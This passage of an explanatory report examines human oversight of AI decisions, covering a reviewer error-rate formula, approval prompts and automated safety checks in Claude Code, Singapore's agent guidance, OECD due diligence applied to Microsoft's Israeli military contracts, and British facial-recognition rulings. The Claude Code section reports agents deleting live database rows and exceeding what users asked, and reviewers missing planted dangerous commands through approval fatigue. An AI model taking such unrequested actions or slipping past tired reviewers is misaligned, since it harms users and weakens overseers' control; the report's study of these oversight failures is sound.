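The first reviewer does more harm than someone who approves everything unread and so leaves the error rate at 5%. She also overrides the software more often than the second reviewer, so a regulator that looked only at override rates might think she was more diligent. A high override rate isn't a sign of good review, although a low one can be a warning sign.

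If software is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, a reviewer must be (1 − *e*)/*e* times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one to break even. That is 19 times when the software is wrong in 5% of cases and 99 times when it is wrong in 1%. More accurate software is therefore harder for a reviewer of the same skill to improve on. The hotel-review AI was wrong in 27% of cases, so its users needed a ratio of only 2.7, but they still fell short.

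The formula assumes yes-or-no decisions, in which overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. A reviewer deciding how many days of nursing care a patient needs may replace one wrong number with another. The formula also counts all errors equally. If each error that the first reviewer fixed would have done ten times as much damage as each one she introduced, her review would do much more good than harm.

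To measure *d* and *f*, an organisation has to test its reviewers on cases with known answers. The 1.2-second reviews reported at Cigna would presumably fix almost no errors, but only a test can show whether a reviewer who spends five minutes reading each file fixes them. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine want the AI Act to require such tests.

### Approval prompts for AI agents

AI agents are harder to review because they can act many times a minute. If an agent asks for permission ten times a minute, its user has six seconds to understand each request. Much of the available data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file.

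Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since most of the commands are probably safe.

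To find out what users miss, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. While they worked on a coding task in a test environment, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that uses AI to decide whether an action is safe. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands.

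The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click quickly also see more requests, so some of the decline may be due to fast clickers making up more of the testers who got that far.

Anthropic, which designed the comparison, sells the agent and benefits when customers let it run for longer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm. The study also measured only dangerous commands, so it can't show how often the testers or the check would have stopped a safe one. But real programmers could do several times better than the 13.6% catch rate and still miss most dangerous commands.

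According to Anthropic's earlier post, a previous version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own employees. A wrongly blocked action usually does little harm because the agent tries another approach, so the formula's *f* matters much less here than it does for a loan application.

That version of the check did worse on real incidents, missing 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes catch an agent's mistakes. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to the automated check was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

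Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have used manual approval for different kinds of work. It also relied on an AI model to grade the harm.

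Many users had already stopped reviewing each step. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. On 14 August, Anthropic began making the automated check the default on several subscription plans. If the check blocks the agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

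Users pay more attention to some requests than to others, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work and 3% of requests for individual actions. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may prefer another approach. But a plan is easier to judge than a single command because it shows what the agent is trying to achieve. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes approving a whole plan as a way to let users exercise judgment where they most want to. However, a user who approves a sensible plan may not see the step where the agent departs from it.

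### How supervision changes with experience

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use, experienced Claude Code users approved actions less often than new users and interrupted the agent more often. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. After about 750 sessions, the share exceeded 40%, according to Blockchain News. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

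These users seem to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because she can refuse the next request. Once she lets the agent run, interrupting becomes her main means of control.

The figures don't show whether this makes the work safer. An experienced user may know better when to step in, or may attempt harder tasks on which the agent goes wrong more often. Anthropic's report, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may only reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they got to know the product.

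The agent can also ask for help. Claude stops to ask questions roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This is useful when the agent is unsure what the user wants, but it gives less protection against mistakes the agent doesn't recognise, which are the ones a reviewer is most needed to catch.

### Singapore's advice on approvals

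IMDA's framework for agents accounts for fatigue and automation bias. Besides checkpoints for sensitive actions, it recommends requiring approval when an agent behaves unusually, such as by picking a delivery route twice as long as usual. The reviewer then sees the cases most likely to be wrong, which raises *e* in the formula, so she can be useful even if she is less accurate. However, she never sees errors that look normal.

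Under the framework, each request should also be short and show the risk, without long logs that few people would read. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the reviewer to write a reason before she approves or refuses. That slows her down and leaves a record for an auditor, though she could paste the same sentence every time.

Tencent's CodeBuddy explains commands in plain language before it runs them. For a long command that copies a database, it tells the user that it will create a compressed backup and leave the original unchanged. Without the explanation, a programmer who can't read the command would be approving it without knowing what it does. But the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed give little reason to expect explanations alone to improve decisions. The explanation also comes from the same system whose command the user is supposed to check.

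IMDA recommends automated monitoring alongside human reviewers, including agents that watch other agents. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', and blocking an agent's actions by default if nobody is available to approve them. An organisation can test the default by taking the approval system offline and seeing whether the agent stops. Comparing reviewers is less reliable, because a team in which everybody approves without reading has no outliers.

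IMDA collected these practices from companies and agencies, and the framework doesn't report experiments measuring how much each one helps. Organisations could test them by planting known errors, as Anthropic did. If they sent each reviewer one harmless fake request a week, they would learn within months whether the shorter requests or the written reasons made any difference.

### The financial regulators' view

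Financial regulators have begun to doubt that keeping a human in the loop is the right aim. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important. On this view, a bank needs people who answer for what its AI does, whether or not anyone approves each decision.

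According to the law firm Freshfields, the FSB considers it sound practice for a bank to match its oversight of each use of AI to how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable that use is. The FSB lists six forms of oversight, starting with human approval of every decision and including human handling of exceptions only. It also says senior managers should set clear limits on the use of AI and provide enough resources to support it.

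A bank's software might check a million card payments a day for fraud. If staff had to approve each payment, at ten seconds each, it would take them nearly 2,800 hours a day, and customers would be waiting at the till. A senior manager can instead decide how many legitimate payments the bank is willing to block, have staff investigate a random sample, and switch the software off if it exceeds that limit. Because she can lose her job for ignoring the results, she has a better reason to find errors than a clerk who has already approved a thousand payments.

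But she can't see the mistakes she is accountable for unless someone takes the sample. Green also wants to move oversight from individual reviewers to the institution, but would require evidence and public approval before an agency uses the tool. The FSB's approach leaves more of the choice to the bank. That suits a company whose regulator can inspect it, but would suit a police force or welfare office less well.

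Overall accountability also doesn't help a customer whose card the bank has wrongly blocked while she is abroad. Even if the bank's total error rate is low, she needs a person who can look at her case and unblock the card. She can give that reviewer information the software doesn't have, an advantage most participants in the experiments lacked.

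## Due diligence: the OECD's six steps and Microsoft's reviews of Israeli military use

A person who checks an AI system's outputs one at a time usually can't tell what the customer wants them for. Due diligence should reveal this, because it looks at a company's products, suppliers and customers as a whole. On 19 February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the first guidance of its kind agreed between governments. All the OECD's member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back the text, but companies don't have to follow it.

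Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military are a good test of the OECD's AI guidance. In May 2025 Microsoft reported finding no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Four months later it disabled services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after a newspaper reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The OECD hadn't yet issued the AI guidance, but its six steps come from general guidance issued in 2018, and Microsoft says its human rights programme is aligned with the OECD's standards for multinational companies.

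### Suppliers, developers and users

The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do. Suppliers provide what AI developers need, such as data, chips, cloud computing and capital. Developers design, build, test, release or run AI systems. Users, such as banks and manufacturers, rely on AI in their own operations or products. (The OECD calls releasing a system "deploying" it, whereas a deployer under the EU AI Act is a user.)

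A company can belong to more than one group. Microsoft is a supplier when it rents out servers and a developer when it sells its own translation software. The distinction matters when the customer is a military, because most of the OECD's advice on screening customers is for developers. The OECD mainly asks suppliers to find out which of their customers build AI, and what kind. The guidance therefore includes little specific advice for a company that only rents storage to an intelligence agency, though the OECD's general standards would still apply.

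### The six steps

A company first adopts policies on responsible conduct and puts particular people in charge of them. The OECD gives all three groups the same advice for this step. The board and senior managers should oversee the work, staff should have a way to raise concerns, and suppliers, resellers and customers should know what the company expects of them. The guidance also suggests including these policies in employees' evaluations. Otherwise, a salesperson who earns a bonus on every contract has a reason not to ask what an army wants the software for.

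The second step is to identify and assess possible harms, and developers have the most to do here. They should keep a register of their systems and consider who will use each one, where, and how someone might foreseeably misuse it. The OECD tells them to consider users such as police forces and intelligence agencies, and places such as conflict zones. They should also consult the people a system may affect, review how humans will oversee its output, and flag high-risk sales for a closer check before approving them.

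Users start this step by listing all the AI they use, and may not need to go further for low-risk tools. For a risky tool, they should ask the developer what harms it has identified and what it has done about them. If the developer won't answer, they can consult outside assessments while they keep asking. Suppliers should ask the same questions of customers who build high-risk systems.

In the third step, the company stops or prevents the harm, or at least reduces it. A developer can improve its training data, hire people to attack the system to find its weaknesses, release it gradually, refuse certain customers or suspend the service. A company using the system can test it independently and consult its workers before using AI to inform decisions about them. Suppliers have less control over the finished system, so they must work mostly through their customers.

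In the fourth step, every company should track whether its measures work. It should look for harms that earlier checks missed, audit its own commitments and periodically reassess its business partners. In the fifth step, it publishes the significant risks it has found, how it ranked them and what it did about them. It may withhold information to protect commercial confidentiality, comply with competition law or maintain security, and the security exception could cover much of a military contract.

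The sixth step is remedy. A company that has caused or contributed to harm should try to restore the people affected to the position they would have been in without it. Depending on the harm, this could mean money, medical care, an apology or shutting the system down.

The OECD describes the steps as simultaneous and ongoing. It offers dozens of practical examples but says they aren't a checklist and won't all suit every company. Many begin with "consider", so a company can consider restricting access for high-risk customers, decide against it, and still have followed the example. An auditor could ask for a record of the decision but couldn't fault the company merely for making it.

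### Causing, contributing and being linked to harm

The OECD adopts the UN Guiding Principles' distinction between causing a harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it, and illustrates each with fictional companies.

In the first example, a company causes harm by itself when it trains a generative AI model on its users' private data without properly informing them, and the model's outputs leak some of the data.

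In the second, a company sells software that monitors workers and flags those who often criticise their employer. A warehouse operator with a record of unlawful union-busting buys it and uses the results to dismiss suspected organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because the intended use is likely to hurt people, the product lacks safeguards and the customer's record makes abuse more likely. If the seller gave the same software to a university for a productivity study, and the university secretly monitored its own staff with it, the seller would not have contributed, because the use it knew about was harmless and the university was not a foreseeable risk.

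In the third example, a company developing a skin cancer detector buys labelled images from a firm whose workers suffer psychologically from viewing graphic pictures all day. The developer is directly linked to this harm through its supplier but has not contributed to it. It should press the supplier to improve. If it keeps buying and does nothing, it may come to contribute to the harm.

A company that is only linked to a harm isn't expected to remedy it, but it should use its influence to get the responsible party to do so. Being linked to a harm rather than contributing to it can therefore save a company a lot of money. Because contribution must also be "substantial", a seller has an incentive to describe its own part as minor. It may also have an incentive not to look too closely at its customers, since documented harm is harder to ignore. The OECD reduces this incentive by considering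 what the seller could have foreseen as well as what it knew.

### Ranking the risks

A cloud company with thousands of customers can't investigate all of them equally. The OECD tells companies to start with the most significant risks, judged by severity and likelihood. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches, and how hard it is to undo. A wrongly refused refund is a minor harm that affects few people and is easy to reverse, while the harm from an AI system that helps track a group of people so that someone can act against them is grave, and may also reach many people and be hard to undo.

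The guidance has no formula for combining severity with likelihood. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that one customer will use its system to pick people for unlawful detention, and a 90% chance that a shop's chatbot will wrongly refuse some refunds. The OECD expects the developer to monitor both risks and have a process for responding to whichever it "considers most significant at that time". The company therefore chooses, but it must be able to show a "credible prioritisation process". The UN Guiding Principles are clearer because they put the most severe harms first when a company can't address everything at once.

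### What to do with leverage

A company can use its leverage over a customer by raising concerns with the customer's senior managers, making future contracts depend on better conduct, asking a regulator to act, or warning that it may end the relationship. The OECD also recommends building leverage into the contract. After a sale, the seller's leverage depends on what the customer still needs from it. A firm that runs the customer's software on its own servers can switch it off, but there is little it can do if it sold the customer a chip outright.

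If the customer doesn't respond, the company should look for more leverage, for instance by acting together with other suppliers as far as competition law allows. The OECD treats ending the relationship as a last resort, acceptable when attempts to improve matters have failed, when they have no realistic chance of working, or when the harm is severe enough. Before leaving, the company should weigh much the same factors as under the UN Guiding Principles, including how crucial the relationship is to its business and whom its departure might hurt, such as patients in a hospital that suddenly loses its software.

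Some companies can't end a relationship with a partner, because only a handful of firms make the most advanced chips and models. A company in this position should record the problem internally, keep monitoring the partner and revisit the decision when circumstances change. This advice is realistic, but the factor of how crucial the relationship is should be interpreted strictly. Otherwise, a company could justify keeping a customer because that customer spends a lot.

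### The case for a voluntary text, and its critics

The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't tell companies which AI harms to address first. This is meant to keep the guidance from going out of date as the technology changes. Companies also face different risks. The worst risk at a data-labelling firm may be to its workers' mental health, while a company selling software to the police should worry more about wrongful arrests. A five-person start-up can't run the same programme as Microsoft, so the effort should be proportionate to a company's size, its involvement and the severity of the harm.

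More than fifty governments with different laws probably also found a voluntary text easier to accept. For each step, the guidance lists related provisions in about 20 other laws and frameworks, which helps a company that must satisfy several at once. It describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". That is fair to a company making an honest start, but a company that starts from a very low level could improve every year and still do serious harm.

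OECD Watch, a network representing civil society groups at the OECD, was disappointed that the final guidance doesn't list the many harms AI can do to people and the environment. It also criticised the guidance for not addressing governments' use of AI, including possible misuse by repressive states. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports that trade unions also objected to the risk-agnostic approach, because it left out concrete recommendations on labour rights.

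These criticisms are partly overstated. The guidance includes a list of high-risk uses, drawn mainly from the EU AI Act, and it tells companies to avoid contributing to the use of AI to repress peaceful protest. But the list has no entry for military intelligence or targeting, and none of the invented companies has a government customer. Suppliers to governments need specific advice because a government, unlike a warehouse operator, can make its contracts secret, change the law that a supplier relies on, and forbid the supplier's employees to discuss what they have seen.

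OECD Watch still recommends the guidance to campaigners, particularly because companies following it must consult affected people at every step. OECD Watch wants campaigners to cite the guidance in complaints.

### Complaints and the EU directive

Governments that adopt the OECD's standards for multinational companies set up National Contact Points, which promote the standards and handle complaints. According to the OECD, anyone can complain about a company's conduct anywhere in the world to the contact point of a country where the company is based or operates. A Palestinian whose calls the Israeli military had recorded could therefore complain about Microsoft to the American or Dutch contact point.

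The contact point offers mediation or a similar procedure. When the case ends, it must publish a final statement, which may include recommendations. This gives people outside the company a way to question its diligence, which Google's bare promise of "due diligence" doesn't provide. But a contact point can't make a company take part, award compensation or impose a fine, so the main consequence of losing is an official statement that investors and journalists can quote.

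The EU has made some due diligence compulsory. Freshfields' *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) notes that binding duties under the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive also apply to certain AI-related risks. The directive requires large companies to identify, prevent and end harm to human rights and the environment, and national authorities can fine them if they don't.

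EU lawmakers narrowed the directive in February 2026, before any company had to comply with it. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. It also covers non-EU companies whose turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. Member states have until July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029. The maximum fine must be 3% of worldwide turnover. The amendments also removed an EU-wide rule on when victims can sue, so that question now depends on each country's law.

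Microsoft is large enough to be covered, but the directive would probably do little about a case like the Israeli one. It applies to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its suppliers, such as the builders of Microsoft's data centres. It also covers partners that distribute, transport or store products for the company, but not what customers do with those products. A lawyer could argue that running the servers is part of Microsoft's own operations, and that the harm arose there.

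### What Microsoft's first review missed

In early 2025 journalists reported that the Israeli military was using AI and Microsoft's Azure cloud platform in the war in Gaza. On 15 May Microsoft acknowledged selling the military advanced AI and cloud services during the war, as Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported for the Associated Press. The company also announced the result of an assessment, which is part of the OECD's second step.

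Microsoft (2025) carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it didn't name, to gather more facts. They interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. Microsoft found "no evidence to date" that its Azure and AI technologies had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. It also found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service, which require customers to apply "human oversight and access controls" to AI.

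Microsoft admitted that it doesn't know how customers use its software on their own servers or devices, and that it couldn't see the ministry's government cloud operations, which other companies supported. Its reviews covered neither, which leaves large gaps in a finding about harm in a war. If the military had used Microsoft software on its own computers to prepare air strikes, the reviews would not have found it. Microsoft also had little way of knowing whether the human oversight its terms required was taking place.

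But neither limit explains what the review missed. Less than three months later, on 6 August, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military spy agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, in Microsoft's own data centres. The newspaper had investigated with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) describes an indiscriminate system that let officers collect, play back and analyse millions of calls a day.

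The OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies the case as AI leading directly to harm, including lethal attacks. The entry relies on press reports, and Microsoft has not confirmed that anyone used the calls to choose targets. Still, the OECD recommends public incident databases as a source for companies' risk assessments, so an entry like this one should prompt a new check even before its claims are proven.

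### What the second review found

Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August 2025 because the Guardian had made what the company called "additional and precise allegations". It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which had technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

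The investigators found this evidence in Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the ministry's files. The first review could presumably have examined the same kinds of record, so Microsoft's lack of access to customer content explains at best part of that review's failure.

One likely reason for the difference is that the Guardian told the investigators what to look for. The first review was meant to determine whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza, which a storage bill can't show, though a bill is much more informative to someone who already suspects that a particular spy agency is storing recorded calls. Smith thanked the Guardian and noted that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not access.

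The first review's interviews may have been another weakness. Davies and Abraham report that senior people at Microsoft worried that some employees in Israel had not told headquarters everything they knew about Unit 8200's work. Several employees who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were reservists. According to the reporters' sources, the second inquiry examined whether employees in Tel Aviv had felt torn between the company and the military after the Hamas-led attacks of 7 October 2023. Microsoft hasn't said whether the first review interviewed any of these employees. If it did, their ties to the military, which was also their customer, may have affected their answers.

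A 2026 shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice centre, argues that Microsoft's due diligence is ineffective because the Guardian found the misuse and Microsoft didn't. The argument is convincing in this case. However, IPJC also blames Microsoft's lack of visibility into customers' own servers, which is irrelevant here because the recordings were kept on Azure.

Microsoft has good reason not to search its customers' files, since hospitals, newspapers and human rights groups use the same cloud and searching their data would create a serious privacy problem. But the second review shows that Microsoft didn't need to read files to spot a risky customer. It knew who the customer was, how much storage it bought and which AI services it used. The OECD advises companies to flag risky sales by the type of user and the place, and an intelligence agency storing large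 amounts of data during a war would meet both criteria. Such a flag wouldn't prove misuse, but it would give Microsoft a reason to question the customer before a newspaper raised the issue.

### Disabling the services

Microsoft's decision to disable services belongs to the third step. Davies and Abraham (2025) report in *Israel/OPT* that Microsoft told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had violated the company's terms of service. Microsoft then switched off particular subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. The Guardian, quoted by Common Dreams (2025), called this the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began.

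Microsoft kept the rest of its business with the ministry, including work on cybersecurity. This is close to what the OECD recommends, since a supplier can end the harmful part of a relationship and keep the rest. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had complied with the terms. A complete withdrawal would have put more pressure on the military, but it could have weakened cyber defences that protect civilians.

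The decision came 50 days after the Guardian's report, which is fairly quick for a company of Microsoft's size. Its effect on the people under surveillance is doubtful. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, notes press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud platform. If it did, the surveillance could continue without Microsoft. A single supplier has little leverage when the customer can buy the same storage elsewhere, which is why the OECD encourages companies to act together.

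### The Nimbus contract

Microsoft could act because it had what it called a "standard commercial relationship" with the ministry, under its ordinary terms. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up that freedom in 2021, when they agreed to provide cloud services to the Israeli government under a contract called Project Nimbus. The Guardian described the contract's terms in October 2025, based on leaked documents. According to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the companies may not restrict how Israeli agencies, security services and military units use the cloud. They also may not suspend or withdraw access, even if Israel has broken their terms of service.

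Israeli officials reportedly wanted these controls because they feared employees or shareholders would pressure the companies to pull out. The worry was reasonable, since Google had already abandoned one military contract, Project Maven, after a staff protest. A government that keeps its tax records and hospital systems on a foreign company's servers also needs to know that they will keep working. But a clause that protected only essential civilian services, and not military units, would meet that need.

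Google disputes the report. It told Engadget (*Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*, 2025) that a request for proposals "does not reflect a final contract", and that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. If so, Google could still suspend a service as Microsoft did. The published extracts can't settle this, because an acceptable use policy may apply to a customer while another clause removes the penalty for breaking it.

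If the Guardian is right, Google and Amazon gave up their strongest leverage before the work began, because the contract forbids them to leave and both sides know it. They could still complain to Israeli officials or decline to renew. Almost all the useful due diligence on a contract like this therefore has to happen before anyone signs.

### What Microsoft changed and disclosed

Microsoft completed its second inquiry on 4 June 2026, and its factual findings hadn't changed since September. Microsoft announced improvements in five areas:

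- a better review of national security work before it signs a contract
- a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its policies when a project or the political situation changes
- more guidance for employees on acceptable use, and on when to report a problem
- more ways for employees to raise concerns, including anonymously

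Most of these changes concern policies and responsibilities, so they belong to the first step. They address several likely causes of the failure. The review of clearances may be the most important, because an employee with a foreign security clearance may not be free to tell headquarters what a customer is doing. But only the reporting channel was already running, and Microsoft gives few dates and no measure of success. The OECD asks for time-bound targets, and without them outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft is late.

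The third change, reviewing the policy when circumstances change, is useful but could also have been stronger. Under the fourth step, companies should reassess particular customers as well. Microsoft doesn't say it will routinely check intelligence agencies' storage and AI use, which was the evidence that mattered in 2025.

Microsoft's disclosure, the fifth step, is better than most companies'. It published an account of both reviews, including the embarrassing change between them. But in the final summary, which is only five pages long, Microsoft doesn't name Unit 8200 or specify which parts of the Guardian's report the evidence supported. It also leaves out the departure of the head of its Israeli business, announced in May 2026, and those of several other managers. Davies and Abraham report that local media linked the head's departure to breaches of the company's code of ethics.

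On 7 May, EFF (a digital rights group), Amnesty International and three other organisations asked Microsoft to release the investigation's findings. Lawyers directed both of Microsoft's reviews, which may make it easier for the company to keep the details confidential. Microsoft can reasonably keep some details secret, for instance to protect witnesses, and still say which allegations it confirmed.

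In a shareholder proposal, IPJC asks Microsoft's board to report on how well the company prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of AI and cloud services. IPJC also raises the case of the American immigration agency ICE, which press reports in 2026 linked to Microsoft's cloud. Employees filed internal ethics reports about the matter. Microsoft says it does not believe that ICE uses its cloud for mass surveillance. After the company's May 2025 review of Israeli military use, investors have good reason to ask what records it checked before saying so.

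### Remedy

Microsoft has announced no remedy for the people whose calls Unit 8200 recorded. On its human rights page, it promises access to remedy where it "may have caused or contributed to" harm. Microsoft's obligation to provide a remedy under this policy or the OECD's guidance depends on whether it contributed to the surveillance or was only linked to it.

An assessment of Microsoft's cloud and AI business, published in June 2023, had already examined whether the company was causing, contributing to or directly linked to harm, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*. The June 2026 summary doesn't specify which of the three applies to Unit 8200.

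The OECD's invented companies suggest arguments for both answers. Azure is a general product with many harmless uses, unlike software built to flag discontented workers, and Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance. Microsoft has also said that its senior executives didn't know what the unit was storing. But the customer was a spy agency whose job is to intercept communications, so this use was easier to foresee than a university's misuse of a research tool. The full findings might show whether Microsoft employees helped the unit while knowing its purpose. If they did, the case for contribution would be strong.

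In Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), published on 7 December, a coalition of legal groups told Microsoft that its products and services are likely "contributing substantially" to Israeli violations of international law. This is close to the OECD's test for contribution, but no court or contact point has ruled on the claim.

A complaint under data protection law may have more effect because the regulator, unlike a National Contact Point, can demand records from the company and fine it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has filed one against Microsoft with Ireland's data protection regulator, and IPJC cites the complaint.

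## Human rights law in court: police facial recognition in Britain

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken human rights law by scanning people's faces in Cardiff. An officer looked at every possible match before the police acted on it, but the force had no clear rules on whom it could search for or where it could put the cameras. In April 2026 the High Court upheld a policy of London's Metropolitan Police that does contain such rules. Both courts applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

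### The test under Article 8

Article 8 protects private life, and Britain's Human Rights Act lets people enforce it in British courts against public bodies such as the police. Measuring someone's face interferes with private life even if a computer deletes the measurements a moment later. The police must then justify the interference in three steps:

1. It must be "in accordance with the law". People must be able to find and understand the rules, and the rules must limit officials' discretion clearly enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.
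2. It must have a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime.
3. It must be necessary and proportionate. British courts ask whether the aim is important enough to limit a right, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the result is a fair balance between the individual and the community.

A police force can fail at the first step even if it has used its cameras sensibly, because this step concerns the rules for using them rather than the results.

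In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted that a police force's own policy can count as "law" if the force publishes it. The police may write some of the rules that limit them, much as Google and the Pentagon do, but a judge decides whether those rules are good enough. A policy doesn't have to settle every case in advance, but it must not leave so much open that the outcome depends on "the will of those who apply it".

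The more intrusive a measure is, the more precise its rules must be. South Wales Police compared its system to taking photographs or using ordinary CCTV. The judges disagreed, because the technology was new, processed sensitive data automatically, and captured large numbers of people of no interest to the police. But they considered it less intrusive than keeping the DNA of unconvicted people.

### How South Wales Police matched faces

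For each deployment, the police mounted cameras on a van or a pole and loaded a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. Most of the pictures were custody photographs. The software converted each passing face into a set of numbers, compared it with the faces on the watchlist, and calculated a similarity score. If the score was above a threshold, the software alerted an officer. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but causes more false alarms. The manufacturer generally suggests a value, but most systems let the police change it.

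The officer compared the two pictures. If he thought they showed different people, nothing further happened. If he thought they matched, he could notify colleagues nearby, who might question, search or arrest the person. The system immediately deleted the measurements of everyone who didn't match, and no officer saw them. Over about 50 deployments, the system may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

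Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had captured him twice, on a busy shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. In December the police were looking for 919 people, including everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The software produced ten alerts, of which eight were correct, and the police made two arrests. They didn't intervene on one of the two false alerts, which implies that they did on the other and that checking the pictures didn't prevent every mistake. Two false alerts are far too few to measure how accurate the officers were.

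### Who and where

Bridges lost in the High Court in 2019. By the time of his appeal, both sides agreed that the police had the power to use the system. They disagreed about whether that power was sufficiently limited, and the Court of Appeal found "too much discretion" on two points.

The first question was who could be on a watchlist. One police document listed suspects, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people, and "other persons where intelligence is required". The court considered the first three categories objective, but the last could include anyone who interested the police. A later document omitted that category, so the force's documents were inconsistent about whom it could search for. Another document required each watchlist to be proportionate and necessary, and limited its size, but didn't specify who could be on it.

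The second point was where the cameras could go. The force's lawyer couldn't point to any text that specified this. The closest was a statement that the police had used the system at "all event types", from music and sports events to indoor arenas. The judges observed that this described past use but set no limit on future use. They suggested that a policy might, for instance, require reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be present. A senior officer usually approved each deployment, but this didn't solve the problem because he had no criteria to apply either.

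The national code on surveillance cameras already required human intervention before facial recognition led to a decision against anyone, and South Wales Police met that requirement. But an officer who compares two pictures decides only whether they show the same person, not whether that person should have been on the watchlist or whether the police should have been scanning that street.

The court left the content of the new rules to the police and the government. This was probably right, since judges know little about where wanted people tend to go. It also meant that a force could comply by writing a fairly permissive policy, as long as it was clear.

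### The officer's check and the equality duty

Under the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Like due diligence, this is a duty of conduct, so an authority can break it without discriminating against anyone. Bridges argued that facial recognition can misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often than others, and that the police had never properly checked whether their software did. He didn't allege that the software was biased.

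The High Court had said this argument had "an air of unreality", partly because an officer reviewed every match. The Court of Appeal held that this "human failsafe" was not enough. The equality duty concerns what an authority finds out before and while it uses a system, and an officer comparing two pictures can't discover whether the software is biased. The judges added that people also misidentify strangers, which is why criminal courts warn juries about eyewitness evidence.

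Another problem with relying on the officer is that human review can reduce the number of mistakes without reducing the inequality between ethnic groups. Suppose the software produces twice as many false matches per thousand passers-by for one group as for another, and officers catch 90% of the false matches in both groups. The first group still suffers wrongful stops at twice the rate of the second.

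A police officer had reviewed about a year of deployments, in which the software produced 290 alerts. Of these, 208 (72%) were false. The false share was 82% for women and 66% for men, although the software had matched many of the women to just two people on the watchlist, whose faces had unusually generic features. About 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones concerned white people. The officer concluded that there was no sign of bias.

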